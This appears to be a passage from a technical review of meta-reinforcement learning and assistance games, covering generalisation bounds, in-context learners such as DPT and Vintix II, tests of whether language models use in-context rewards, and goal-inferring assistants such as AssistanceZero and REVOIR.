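Theorists have tried to limit in advance how much reward an agent can lose on new tasks. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, or within some other known range, and that designers draw the n training tasks independently from one distribution. The bound then has three parts:

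average reward in training − average reward on new tasks ≤ [√(2D) + √(2I₁/n) + √(2I₂/n)] / (1 − γ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the test distribution. I₁ measures how much the shared weights depend on the particular training tasks, and I₂ adds up how much each adapted policy depends on its own task. The I₁ part shrinks as n grows. The I₂ part doesn't vanish even with infinitely many tasks, because I₂ grows with the number of tasks. D doesn't depend on n.

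The bound becomes useless even when D is fairly small. With γ = 0.99, no agent can earn more than a discounted total of 100, and the first part of the bound is 100 × √(2D), so the bound excludes nothing once D is above 0.5. If nine in ten test tasks come from the training distribution and the rest are new, D is log(1/0.9), or 0.105. The first part alone then allows a loss of 46, although the new tasks can contribute at most a tenth of 100, or 10. If all the test tasks are new, as in most of the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, D is infinite.

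Liu also splits the divergence into separate terms for the starting states, the transitions and the rewards, which shows where a shift comes from. But the reward term can be infinite too. If a tile's reward is exactly 0.5 in training and exactly 0.4 in the test, the two reward distributions have no value in common, so even this small change makes the term infinite.

A second bound avoids the divergence by assuming that the test tasks are a strict subset of the training tasks, which excludes new reward functions. Under this bound, widening the prior by adding many training tasks unrelated to the test tasks can make the guarantee worse. A third bound covers a version of MAML with random noise in both of its updates, and it includes the same divergence as the first.

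For agents that learn from recorded data, the difficulty lies in inferring the task code. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error that inferring the task adds to an agent's predicted value. If the inferred code gives rewards that are wrong by at most ε and makes no error about transitions, the added error is at most ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1 to the predicted value's error. The result assumes that ε is small for whatever task the agent faces, which may not hold when the reward structure is new. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes task inference as least reliable when rewards are sparse or the task lies outside the training distribution. Larger models have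 not removed the problem either. According to *Vintix II* (2026), an earlier transformer trained to act in many domains did well on its training tasks but had limited success on unseen ones.

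## Transformers that read rewards in their context

A transformer can take an agent's whole record of actions and rewards as input, whereas a recurrent agent such as RL² has to compress it into a memory. Some researchers train a transformer on many tasks to choose good actions based on such records. Others put past attempts and their scores into the prompt of an ordinary language model and hope it learns from them. Systems of both kinds improve with experience, but the evidence that the rewards cause the improvement is good only for the specially trained transformers.

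### Learning to explore from labelled examples

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a transformer trained to predict the best action. Each training example contains a record of actions and rewards from one task, the current state, and a label giving the best action in that state. A program that knows the task can supply the label. The network outputs a probability for every action, and training minimises its log loss on the label.

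The network learns to explore without being explicitly trained to. Suppose that one of two levers, A and B, pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and that A is the better one in half of the training tasks. Among training examples in which A has been pressed once and paid, A is the better lever in 70%. The loss is then lowest when the network outputs 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. In use, the agent draws its next action from these probabilities, so it still tries B 30% of the time. After three payments in a row from A, it would try B only 7% of the time.

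This is how Thompson sampling behaves. It draws one task at random from the posterior and takes the best action for that task. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT chooses actions with the same probabilities as Thompson sampling if the network fits its training distribution perfectly. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires the network to see what it has done so far in the episode, so that it keeps acting on a single draw. The network in their experiments did not receive this input, so there the match is only approximate.

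In the proof, the training tasks act as the prior, including the prior over which actions can be best. If waiting was never the best action in any training task, it never appeared as a label, and a perfectly trained network would give it probability zero whatever rewards were in its context, even if a new reward function made waiting the best action.

Their guarantee on regret has the same limit:

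average regret over K episodes ≤ C × Õ(H^(3/2) × S × √(A × K))

Here H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio, over all tasks, of a task's share of the test to its share of training. If a task made up 1% of training and makes up the whole test, C is 100. If the test includes a task that training excluded, no finite C exists and the guarantee gives no bound.

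### Unfamiliar noise and unfamiliar reward types

In the main experiment, each task had five levers, with mean rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each reward had normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 500 presses, DPT matched Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method, which presses the lever with the highest plausible mean reward. The levers differed only in their rewards, so an agent that ignored rewards could not have performed this well.

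Lee and colleagues then changed the amount of noise and, in another test, replaced the rewards with ones that were always 0 or 1. DPT had not trained on either change, but it still performed well without retraining.

The tasks in the second test lie outside the training prior, but their data are possible under it, because normal noise allows any payment. Exact inference under that prior depends only on each lever's average payment and number of presses, so with enough presses it finds the right average for a lever that pays 0 or 1. Its posterior narrows too quickly, since the variance of such payments can be 0.25 and the prior assumes 0.09. It still ends up favouring the best lever, because the nearest hypothesis in the support has the right average payments, and the choice depends only on those.

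A change in the range of the payments would do more harm. Suppose that two levers paid about 5 and 6 on average. The prior allows no average above 1, so exact inference would put both averages just below 1. If each lever had been pressed equally often, it would give the one averaging 6 only a 5/9 (56%) probability of being better, however many presses there were. A trained network might do better or worse, since payments of 5 and 6 would be far outside its training data.

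DPT can also learn structure without being given a description of it. In another experiment, the average payouts of ten levers all depended on the same two hidden numbers, so the payout from one lever gave information about the others. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that didn't use this relationship. DPT still learned to use it, and performed nearly as well as an algorithm that was given this relationship in advance.

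In Dark Room, a 10-by-10 grid, the agent had to find an invisible goal that gave a reward of 1 for every step spent on it. Training used 80 of the cells as goals, and the test used the other 20. Given the record of an agent that moved at random and averaged 1.1 points, DPT scored 61.5. However, the researchers chose the 80 training goals at random, so most test goals were right beside training goals. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection to such tests in general, because an agent trained on the black squares of a chessboard may reach the white ones by interpolation.

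### Records from experts, and rewards that change

DPT's robustness depends on how its training records were produced. In *In-Context Curiosity*, Yang and Chen (2025) trained it on records in which the best lever was pressed unusually often, and its regret rose steeply as they made the test payments noisier. More noise increases regret for any method, but the increase was smaller for a variant of DPT that they trained to explore more. The variant's advantage was small when the training records were varied, and it faded at the highest noise levels. The experiments were small, and Yang and Chen present them as a proof of concept.

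In the extreme case, an expert who knows the best lever produces every training record. The lever in the record is then always the right answer, so the network can reach the lowest possible loss without using the rewards. In use, the network guesses its first lever. That guess then appears in the record where the expert's choice appeared during training, so the network repeats it forever. The theorem on Thompson sampling excludes such records because it requires that whoever chose the actions knew no more about the task than the record shows.

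A reward function may also change while the agent is acting. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that success on new tasks doesn't show that an agent can handle such a change, because the change makes its older records misleading. DPT seems poorly suited to this. Its training on the five levers shuffled each record and never changed a task midway, so it didn't teach the model to give recent rewards more weight. Suppose lever A gives an average reward of 0.8 for 100 presses and then drops to 0.2, while lever B always gives 0.5. An agent that goes by the overall average needs another 100 presses of A before B looks better.

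### Vintix II on 46 unseen tasks

*Vintix II* (2026) scales DPT to 928 million parameters and 209 training tasks in ten domains, from robot hands to heating systems. Most of these tasks need continuous actions, so the network starts from random noise and turns it step by step into an action instead of choosing from a list. It can still draw actions from a distribution, as Thompson sampling requires.

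The researchers held out 46 tasks for testing. A score of 0 matches the performance of random actions, and 1 matches that of the demonstrator that supplied the training labels. The table gives the scores of agents that started with an empty record.

| Domain | What is new in the unseen tasks | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | gravity and viscosity | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
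| Industrial-Benchmark | a setting of 80–100 instead of 0–75 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | road layout | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CityLearn (energy use) | months of the year | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | weather | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| ControlGym | the system to be controlled | −4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kinetix (physics puzzles) | the puzzle | 0.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | the kind of manipulation | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
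| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | the kind of manipulation | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| HumEnv (humanoid) | the reward | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The high scores are mostly for familiar tasks under new conditions. In HumEnv, where the body and controls stay the same and only the reward differs, the agent did barely better than chance. This is the closest test of a new reward function in the set, but it is weak evidence. The agent also scored 0.4 or less on seven of the twelve HumEnv tasks it had trained on, so it may just be bad at controlling a humanoid.

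The Kinetix results are a little more informative. The agent has to bring two particular shapes together while keeping clear of others. The researchers removed the colours that mark these shapes, so the agent had to work out the reward from its record. It scored 1.0 on most of the training puzzles, but 0.4 or less on five of the six unseen ones. The unseen puzzles were deliberately hard, which explains part of the gap.

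One Bi-DexHands task counts as 0 because the agent could not attempt it. None of the network's input and output layers fitted the format of the task's observations and actions.

Demonstrations helped the agent on the robot arm tasks but not on the humanoid tasks. With a record of expert behaviour in its input, it scored between 0.9 and 1.0 on three of the five unseen manipulations. Such a record contains good actions as well as rewards, so the agent could have succeeded by imitation. Imitation could also explain the result of another test, in which the network's choice of action narrowed as its record grew from nothing to 500 steps. The researchers take the narrowing as a sign of posterior sampling, but the steps came from a demonstrator, and an imitator's choices would narrow too.

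### Keeping within a cost limit

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a second signal, a cost, and asks the agent to keep the expected cost of every episode below a budget δ that the user sets. Its method, SCARED, uses reinforcement learning instead of labels, and the network receives the budget as an input. In training, the agent maximises

total reward − λ × (sum, over episodes, of the cost above δ)

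An episode within the budget adds nothing to the penalty, so the agent gains nothing by lowering its cost further. The weight λ rises while the highest episode cost exceeds δ and falls otherwise. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, if this process converges, it converges to a policy that earns the most reward possible within the budget.

In the simplest test, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. It sees only its own position, and each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in the test. Over successive test episodes, SCARED earned more reward and incurred less cost without any change to its weights. It also took more risks when its cost budget was larger, and nearly all its episodes stayed within the budget. Two methods that update their weights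 during the test did worse at limiting costs, and their behaviour didn't change with the budget.

Because the obstacles are invisible, a falling cost means that the agent used the cost signals in its record. This is the best evidence here for learned caution in new surroundings. However, the surroundings were not entirely new. In training, the probability of an obstacle fell exponentially with distance from the centre but never reached zero, so layouts with obstacles at the edges were rare but possible.

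The agent also received a penalty for each obstacle it hit, on the same scale as in training, so it never had to decide whether something was harmful. It could hit a few obstacles while it learned where they were. With lava, the first contact might destroy the robot, and if the designers hadn't thought of lava, there would be no penalty signal either. The paper warns that risk remains where there are "unmodeled hazards".

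### Language models with true, false and missing rewards

Language models also tend to improve when their prompt contains earlier attempts at a task and the reward for each. Song and others (2025) argued that this makes them reinforcement learners. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim by falsifying the rewards.

The tasks were two sets of programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes, and ScienceWorld, a text game about carrying out school science experiments. The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, attempted each programming problem 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times, and saw up to ten of its earlier attempts each time. The rewards shown with those attempts were true, random, missing, or flipped. Flipping gave the best attempt the lowest reward and the worst attempt the highest.

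The model clearly did better with a record containing true rewards than with no record. It did about as well when the rewards were random or missing, and only slightly worse on the programming problems when they were flipped. On one of the two sets, it scored 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098), so a modest benefit from true rewards is still possible.

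In that experiment, different rewards could lead to different attempts, which then entered the record. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran another in which the record always held the same five attempts and only the rewards varied. They tested six models on 60 programming problems each. Three have public weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct), and three are proprietary (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Of the 360 problem-model pairs, 213 showed no improvement over having no record. Another 133 improved at least as much with flipped or random rewards as with true ones, and the remaining 14 improved most with true rewards.

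The figure of 14 probably overstates how insensitive the model is to reward. If the three versions differed only by luck and never tied, the one with true rewards would do best in at least 49 (a third) of the 147 pairs that improved. The count is most likely so much lower because many pairs tied, and the researchers counted ties as insensitive to the reward. But when the model solves a problem every time, whatever the rewards, we can't tell whether it would have used them.

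### Repeating what is in the record

Kwon and colleagues tested how the models used the record by measuring how much more likely Qwen-3.5-9B was to produce an attempt when that attempt was in its input. Without any rewards, showing the worst attempt raised that attempt's log-probability by 0.416 per token (a token is a word or part of one), which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely. Adding a reward changed the increase by at most 0.058, or about 14%.

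The 14% is specific to the comparison between a falsely high reward and no reward. Replacing the true low reward with the falsely high one changed the figure by 0.114, or 27%. For the best attempt, adding the reward seemed to matter more than showing the attempt itself. The model reproduced that attempt in 1.1% of its answers without a record, in 1.8% when shown the attempt without a reward, and in 3.0% when shown the attempt with its high reward.

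The effects all went in the direction reinforcement learning would predict, so the model does read the rewards. But the effects were too weak to stop it from copying failures. The model produced the worst attempt in 0.7% of its answers when it saw no record, and in 2.5% when it saw that attempt with its true, low reward. Marking every attempt as a failure, or telling the model to try something different, hardly reduced copying. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the share of answers that repeated it from 3.0% to more than 13%.

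The attempts in the record didn't have to make sense. On one set of programming problems, the average reward was 0.245 with real attempts and 0.243 when their lines were shuffled. It dropped to 0.122 when the attempts came from a different problem. The model apparently used the record as a reminder of what an answer to this problem looks like.

### Signs that rewards can count for more

Kwon and colleagues tested six small and mid-sized models, none with more than 100 billion parameters. Much stronger models exist, and Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that larger models learn from examples differently.

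Some of their own results also suggest the opposite. When they replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipped rewards did hurt performance. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought before answering, it produced the best attempt in 5.7% of its answers and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without one. Reasoning may have helped it use the rewards, or it may have noticed which program was wrong without using them. Testing written thoughts with flipped rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

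A separate program can also use the rewards to choose which attempts to show the model. Showing the model only its highest-scoring attempts worked better than showing it the lowest-scoring ones.

### How an unused reward differs from a wrong prior

An agent with a wrong prior still learns from its rewards. Suppose its prior odds are 99 to 1 that a lever gives a reward with probability 0.3 rather than the true 0.7. By Bayes' rule, six rewards in a row are enough to make 0.7 the more probable value. If the agent gave each reward only a tenth of the proper weight, it would need 55 in a row, and if it gave them no weight, its odds would never change.

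Flipping the rewards distinguishes an agent with a wrong prior from one that barely uses its rewards. If 20 rewards are changed to 20 misses, the agent with a wrong prior will usually reach a very different conclusion. Even if its prior excludes the true task, the rewards still determine which of the wrong hypotheses it settles on. The agent that barely uses its rewards will behave much the same in both cases.

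The remedies also differ. Adding more kinds of task to training can correct a wrong prior about tasks, but it doesn't help an agent that can succeed on all of them without using the rewards. That agent needs training tasks in which the right answer can be found only from the rewards, as with DPT's levers. Language models may copy what is in their context because they were trained on a lot of text in which examples are meant to be followed. One could also call this a wrong prior, but it would concern what a record means rather than which rewards are likely.

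A model that makes weak use of its rewards is a serious problem for a designer who wants to correct it through them. A low score beside a bad action may not make the model less likely to repeat it, and showing the action at all may make it more likely. Steady improvement also does not prove that a model has inferred what is being rewarded.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond the tasks in the study. A programming problem states what the program should do, so a model can often judge an attempt without its score, and it then makes sense to ignore a false score. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore cases in which the rewards conflict with what the model already prefers. A stricter test would use tasks like the five levers, where a language model could distinguish good actions from bad ones only by their rewards.

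## Assistants trained to infer a person's goal

People seldom put a number on each thing an assistant does. They start a job themselves, ask for help or undo the assistant's work, and the assistant has to infer from this what they want. An assistance game describes that situation mathematically. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and the person's goal θ. The person knows θ and the assistant doesn't. Each goal is a task in the sense used so far, and the assistant starts with a prior over goals. After each of the person's actions, it can update this prior by Bayes' rule:

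P(θ | a_H, s) ∝ P(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ)

The last factor is the human model, the probability that a person with goal θ would act this way. The assistant tries to maximize the expected total of the shared reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that this objective gives the assistant a reason to reduce its uncertainty and removes an incentive to deceive, because its reward depends on the person's goal, not their approval.

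Finding the best strategy is hard even when the prior is known. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the same pair plays repeatedly. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have achieved, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The average shortfall from this 63% benchmark shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee covers only total reward, so it allows serious mistakes early on.

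### When exact inference overrides a correction

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a small example to show how much depends on the robot's model of the person. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each has one more to place. The person goes first. Goal A is to put both remaining blocks at the side, and goal B is to put one at the side and the other on top. The robot assumes that the person picks at random among the moves that would be right for someone working alone.

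A person who wants A must then place a block at the side, while a person who wants B could start with either move. A block at the side therefore has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If the prior probability of A is b, the posterior after such a move is 2b / (1 + b). With b = 0.3 this is 0.46, so the robot still favours B and puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the move fits only B, and the robot adds a block at the side. The pair ends up with B either way, and this happens whenever the robot's prior for B is above 2/3, even if the person wants A.

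Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by changing the human model, leaving the prior and Bayes' rule as they were. Their robot assumes that the person chooses a move with the robot's reaction in mind. Such a person would place a block at the side to signal A and on top to signal B, so if the person is perfectly rational, a single move reveals the goal, whatever the prior. But the robot still chooses only between the two goals on its list, so a person who wanted a third shape would have no move that conveyed it.

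### Shah's objection

In that example, people programmed the robot to make the inference. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the safety of assistance games carries over to systems built by deep learning. Training searches for a program that scores well, and the program it finds is the intelligent part of the system. For the system to have that safety, the program itself would have to keep track of its uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by observing them. But nobody designs the program. Training constrains its behaviour only on the training inputs, and many programs behave alike on those inputs, including some that reason about people's goals and some that don't.

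An assistant that has learned to help people build houses may assign probabilities to the houses a person could be building and update them as the person works. Or it may have picked up habits, such as digging out any rectangle the person outlines. Both kinds of assistant could earn the same reward throughout training. Their behavior might differ only in a situation that training never produced, such as the person repeatedly filling the hole back in. The first assistant would treat this as evidence about the goal, while the second might keep digging.

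Shah likes assistance games as a description of what we want from an assistant, and would be more enthusiastic about them as a method if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search. He also doubts the method because it needs explicit probabilities over a vast space of possible rewards, which nobody has good techniques for. He is less sure of another concern, that a slightly wrong model of the human could lead to a badly wrong reward, because people provide a great deal of evidence about the things they care about most.

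AssistanceZero is a good test of the objection because it combines deep learning with an explicit search.

### How AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house whose design only the person can see. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is another such grid. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the world closer to the goal and −1 if it moves the world further away. The goals come from CraftAssist, a dataset of houses that study participants built when asked to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down oversized houses that were no more than twice the allowed size, and kept separate sets of houses for training and testing.

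Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a network end to end to turn observations into actions. The network has to learn to predict the house and act on the prediction at the same time, from a shared reward that is noisy because it also depends on what the person does. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward is that placing and breaking blocks tends to be a mistake, so the network learns to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the person from building in order to do it itself.

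AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A single network reads the history and gives four outputs:

- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next
- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total future reward

A search then uses these outputs to look ahead. It picks a promising action for the assistant, draws a reply from the predicted actions of the person, works out the resulting state, and repeats this until it reaches a history it has not yet examined. It adds the network's estimate of the reward from there on and passes the total back to the earlier actions. Nobody tells the search the real goal, so it averages the reward of each step over the predicted goals:

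expected reward = sum over goals θ of P(θ | history) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

If the network gives a 70% chance that an empty location should hold stone and a 30% chance that it should stay empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the chance of stone is only 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant should wait for more of the person's moves. A pessimistic planner, like the one in inverse reward design, would value the placement at −1 in both cases. AssistanceZero averages over the possibilities, so its caution comes from the probabilities and the penalty for wrong blocks.

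The assistant's prior is in its predictions of the house. Training scores these with the log loss, so for histories that occur in training, the best possible prediction is the Bayesian posterior under the training houses. But the predictions tended to overfit to the houses seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building work fell from 25% to 18%, though the error margins overlap. Without a memory of earlier steps, the assistant contributed nothing, which suggests that it relies on what the person has done so far.

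### Results with simulated and real builders

The table shows averages on test houses. In the first five rows, the simulated person is trained to imitate human players. In the last four, it also plans ahead, which brings its building speed close to that of real people.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
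| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, fine-tuned on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant's training resembles the first stage companies use to turn language models into chatbots. It learned from recordings of only nine sessions with a human assistant, whereas AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well fine-tuning would work with plentiful data. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the next stage, training on human ratings, because single moves in this game are hard to judge.

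Sixteen people then built a test house alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a person broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them, as an assistant that infers goals should.

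The choice of human model also affected how well these assistants worked. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight simulated people and tested each assistant with all eight. The simulated people that simply maximised reward predicted real players' actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. Recordings of five real players over 18 sessions were enough to build much better assistants.

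The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same dataset as the training houses, so the results show that it can infer new goals of a familiar kind. Laidlaw and colleagues report no test with goals unlike the training houses, such as a bridge or a pit. They put the number of possible goals at over 10^400, but the network learned from a collection of houses which goals to expect.

A bridge would be out of distribution, but the network could still represent it, because its output can describe any arrangement of the ten block types. It might recognise the bridge after a few blocks, or it might keep predicting a roof. A new reward structure would be harder to handle. If the person wanted to place the last block themselves, no arrangement of blocks would represent that wish, so the search could not take it into account.

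Part of Shah's objection therefore does not apply to AssistanceZero, because people wrote the rule that weighs possible rewards by their probabilities and looks ahead, so training did not have to discover it. But the probabilities come from a learned network, which training constrained only on histories of people building houses. The assistant does as well on houses without search as with it, which shows that training gave the network the benefits of planning. With search switched off, however, the assistant is exactly the kind of learned program that Shah describes, and its performance on houses is no evidence that it would choose the same actions as the search if the person were building a bridge.

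Other work has tested assistants on new kinds of goal. *On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-set Embodied Assistance* (2026) used synthetic data to train large models to coach and correct players of the cooking game Overcooked, then tested them on unfamiliar mistakes and new recipes. New recipes demanded more of the training data, which had to cover how actions, goals and results relate. The models performed worse when the written reasoning steps fell outside the training distribution.

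### Learning a prior over rewards from demonstrations

Other systems infer the reward and leave the planning to a separate algorithm. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) does this with a network that turns images into rewards. A few demonstrations can't determine such a network, because many reward functions would explain them. The paper's method, MandRIL, uses MAML to find starting weights from which a small update on a few demonstrations gives a reward that also explains other demonstrations of the same task. The update makes the demonstrated routes more probable, where the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

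The starting weights act as the prior because a few small steps can only reach nearby reward functions. For a linear model with a quadratic loss, taking these steps is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on the starting weights. Xu and colleagues call this equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks. The method returns a single reward function, with no measure of its uncertainty.

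"Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which introduces MandRIL, assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks. In one of its tests, an agent had to reach one object in a landscape, avoid two others and prefer some terrains. After seeing demonstrations, it had to navigate with the same objects in new positions. With few demonstrations, MandRIL did better than the alternatives, even when the objects were pictures absent from training. Two networks that had to learn the whole inference procedure, as RL² does, overfitted badly. With 20 or more demonstrations, training a reward network from scratch worked as well as MandRIL.

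The other test took place in simulated homes, where the agent had to go to an object or carry it somewhere. With five demonstrations in unseen houses, MandRIL succeeded in 82.6% of tasks, compared with 76.5% for training from scratch. Before it was updated on the demonstrations, MandRIL succeeded in only 25.3%, so the prior alone was not enough. Most of its advantage over training from scratch came from the carrying tasks, where it succeeded in 56.3%, compared with 48.1%.

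These tests changed the objects, their positions and the houses, but not the form of the reward. Like MAML, MandRIL could in principle adapt to other forms of reward, though only to the extent that they can be inferred from the demonstrations.

### Learning from several kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, ratings, and stops, in which a person halts the agent. Each kind has its own hand-written likelihood. The paper models the probability of a stop at each step as 1 − exp(−λD), where D is the reward recently lost through poor actions and λ is the person's strictness. With λ = 1, a loss of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of a stop, and a loss of 2 gives 86%.

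MAVRL trains a network to output a mean and a variance for the reward of each state, or of each action in each state. The prior is an explicit normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Earlier tasks do not shape this prior, because MAVRL trains a new network for each problem. Training favours outputs that fit the feedback and penalises departures from the prior.

With exact inference and independent rewards, a state's reward would keep its prior if no feedback concerned that state, as the lava weight did in inverse reward design. MAVRL doesn't guarantee this because it applies the penalty to batches of states drawn from the feedback. Training therefore doesn't tie the network's output to mean 0 and variance 1 for states absent from the feedback, and the network could output a confident reward for lava. Shah's point about unconstrained inputs applies here even though people wrote down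 the prior and all the likelihoods.

To test robustness, Baur and colleagues learned rewards under normal conditions, then used them unchanged to train new policies in altered environments. They made actions in grid worlds more random, changed the lengths of a pendulum's links, and strengthened gravity and wind in a moon-landing game. Rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback together generally held up better than direct imitation of the demonstrations. They also held up better than rewards learned from a single kind, except in the moon-landing game, where rewards learned from demonstrations alone did very well. The agent's goal stayed the same throughout, so the experiments tested new dynamics but not new goals.

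Baur and colleagues also made the feedback noisier or more lenient than the method's likelihoods specified. On three grid worlds, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were wrong. Poor demonstrations cut it to between 38% and 77%, although each grid had only one demonstration among 385 pieces of feedback. The method modeled that demonstration as coming from a near-perfect expert, so it gave it far too much weight. All the feedback was simulated, and real people may depart from the assumptions in other ways.

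### What an explicit planner can repair

MAVRL estimates its uncertainty but doesn't yet use it to decide which feedback to collect. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system whose planner uses such uncertainty to decide whether to ask the user a question. A language model proposes several readings of the user's request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

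Suppose two readings have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1. Acting at once earns 0.6 on average, and asking first earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the system asks. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, acting at once would earn 0.95 on average, so the system wouldn't ask.

In a test on household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, REVOIR's calculation often favored answering first. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly and asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. These results are good evidence that an explicit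 calculation can fix a poor learned habit about when to ask.

REVOIR's calculation can only consider interpretations of the user's goal that the language model proposes, so the prior is contained in those proposals. If the model proposes only one, every simulated answer confirms it. Asking a question then appears useless, and REVOIR acts at once, even if the user meant something else. The user's correction may lead the model to propose the right interpretation later, but that may be too late if the first action did lasting harm.

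A robot can sometimes detect that the right goal is missing from its list. For a person pushing a robot arm, Bobu, Bajcsy, Fisac and Dragan measure how efficiently the push changed the features the robot knows about:

β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and k is the number of joints in the robot arm, which is seven. If the squared efforts of u and u* are 10 and 9, β is 3.5, and the person probably meant to change a known feature. If they are 10 and 3, β is 0.5, and the person probably wanted something else. In recordings of 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting.

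This check becomes weaker as the set of goals grows. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a rich set may always contain some wrong goal that explains the person's behaviour fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing goal for slight noise. AssistanceZero's network, which can describe any arrangement of blocks, would be an extreme case, because some arrangement fits almost anything a person might build. More varied data makes it less likely that one wrong goal will fit everything. The check also cannot distinguish a missing goal from a faulty model of the person.

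## Networks trained to avoid choices they do not recognise

An agent can detect unfamiliar situations by using several networks trained separately on the same tasks and treating disagreement between their predictions as a sign that a situation is new. Grau-Moya and colleagues built meta-trained agents around such an ensemble. The agents learned to avoid marbles of a colour that had never appeared in training, but only when other unfamiliar marbles had given poor rewards. Later work suggests that the networks' predictions may agree in the situations where the agent most needs a warning.

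### Why a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't mind the unknown

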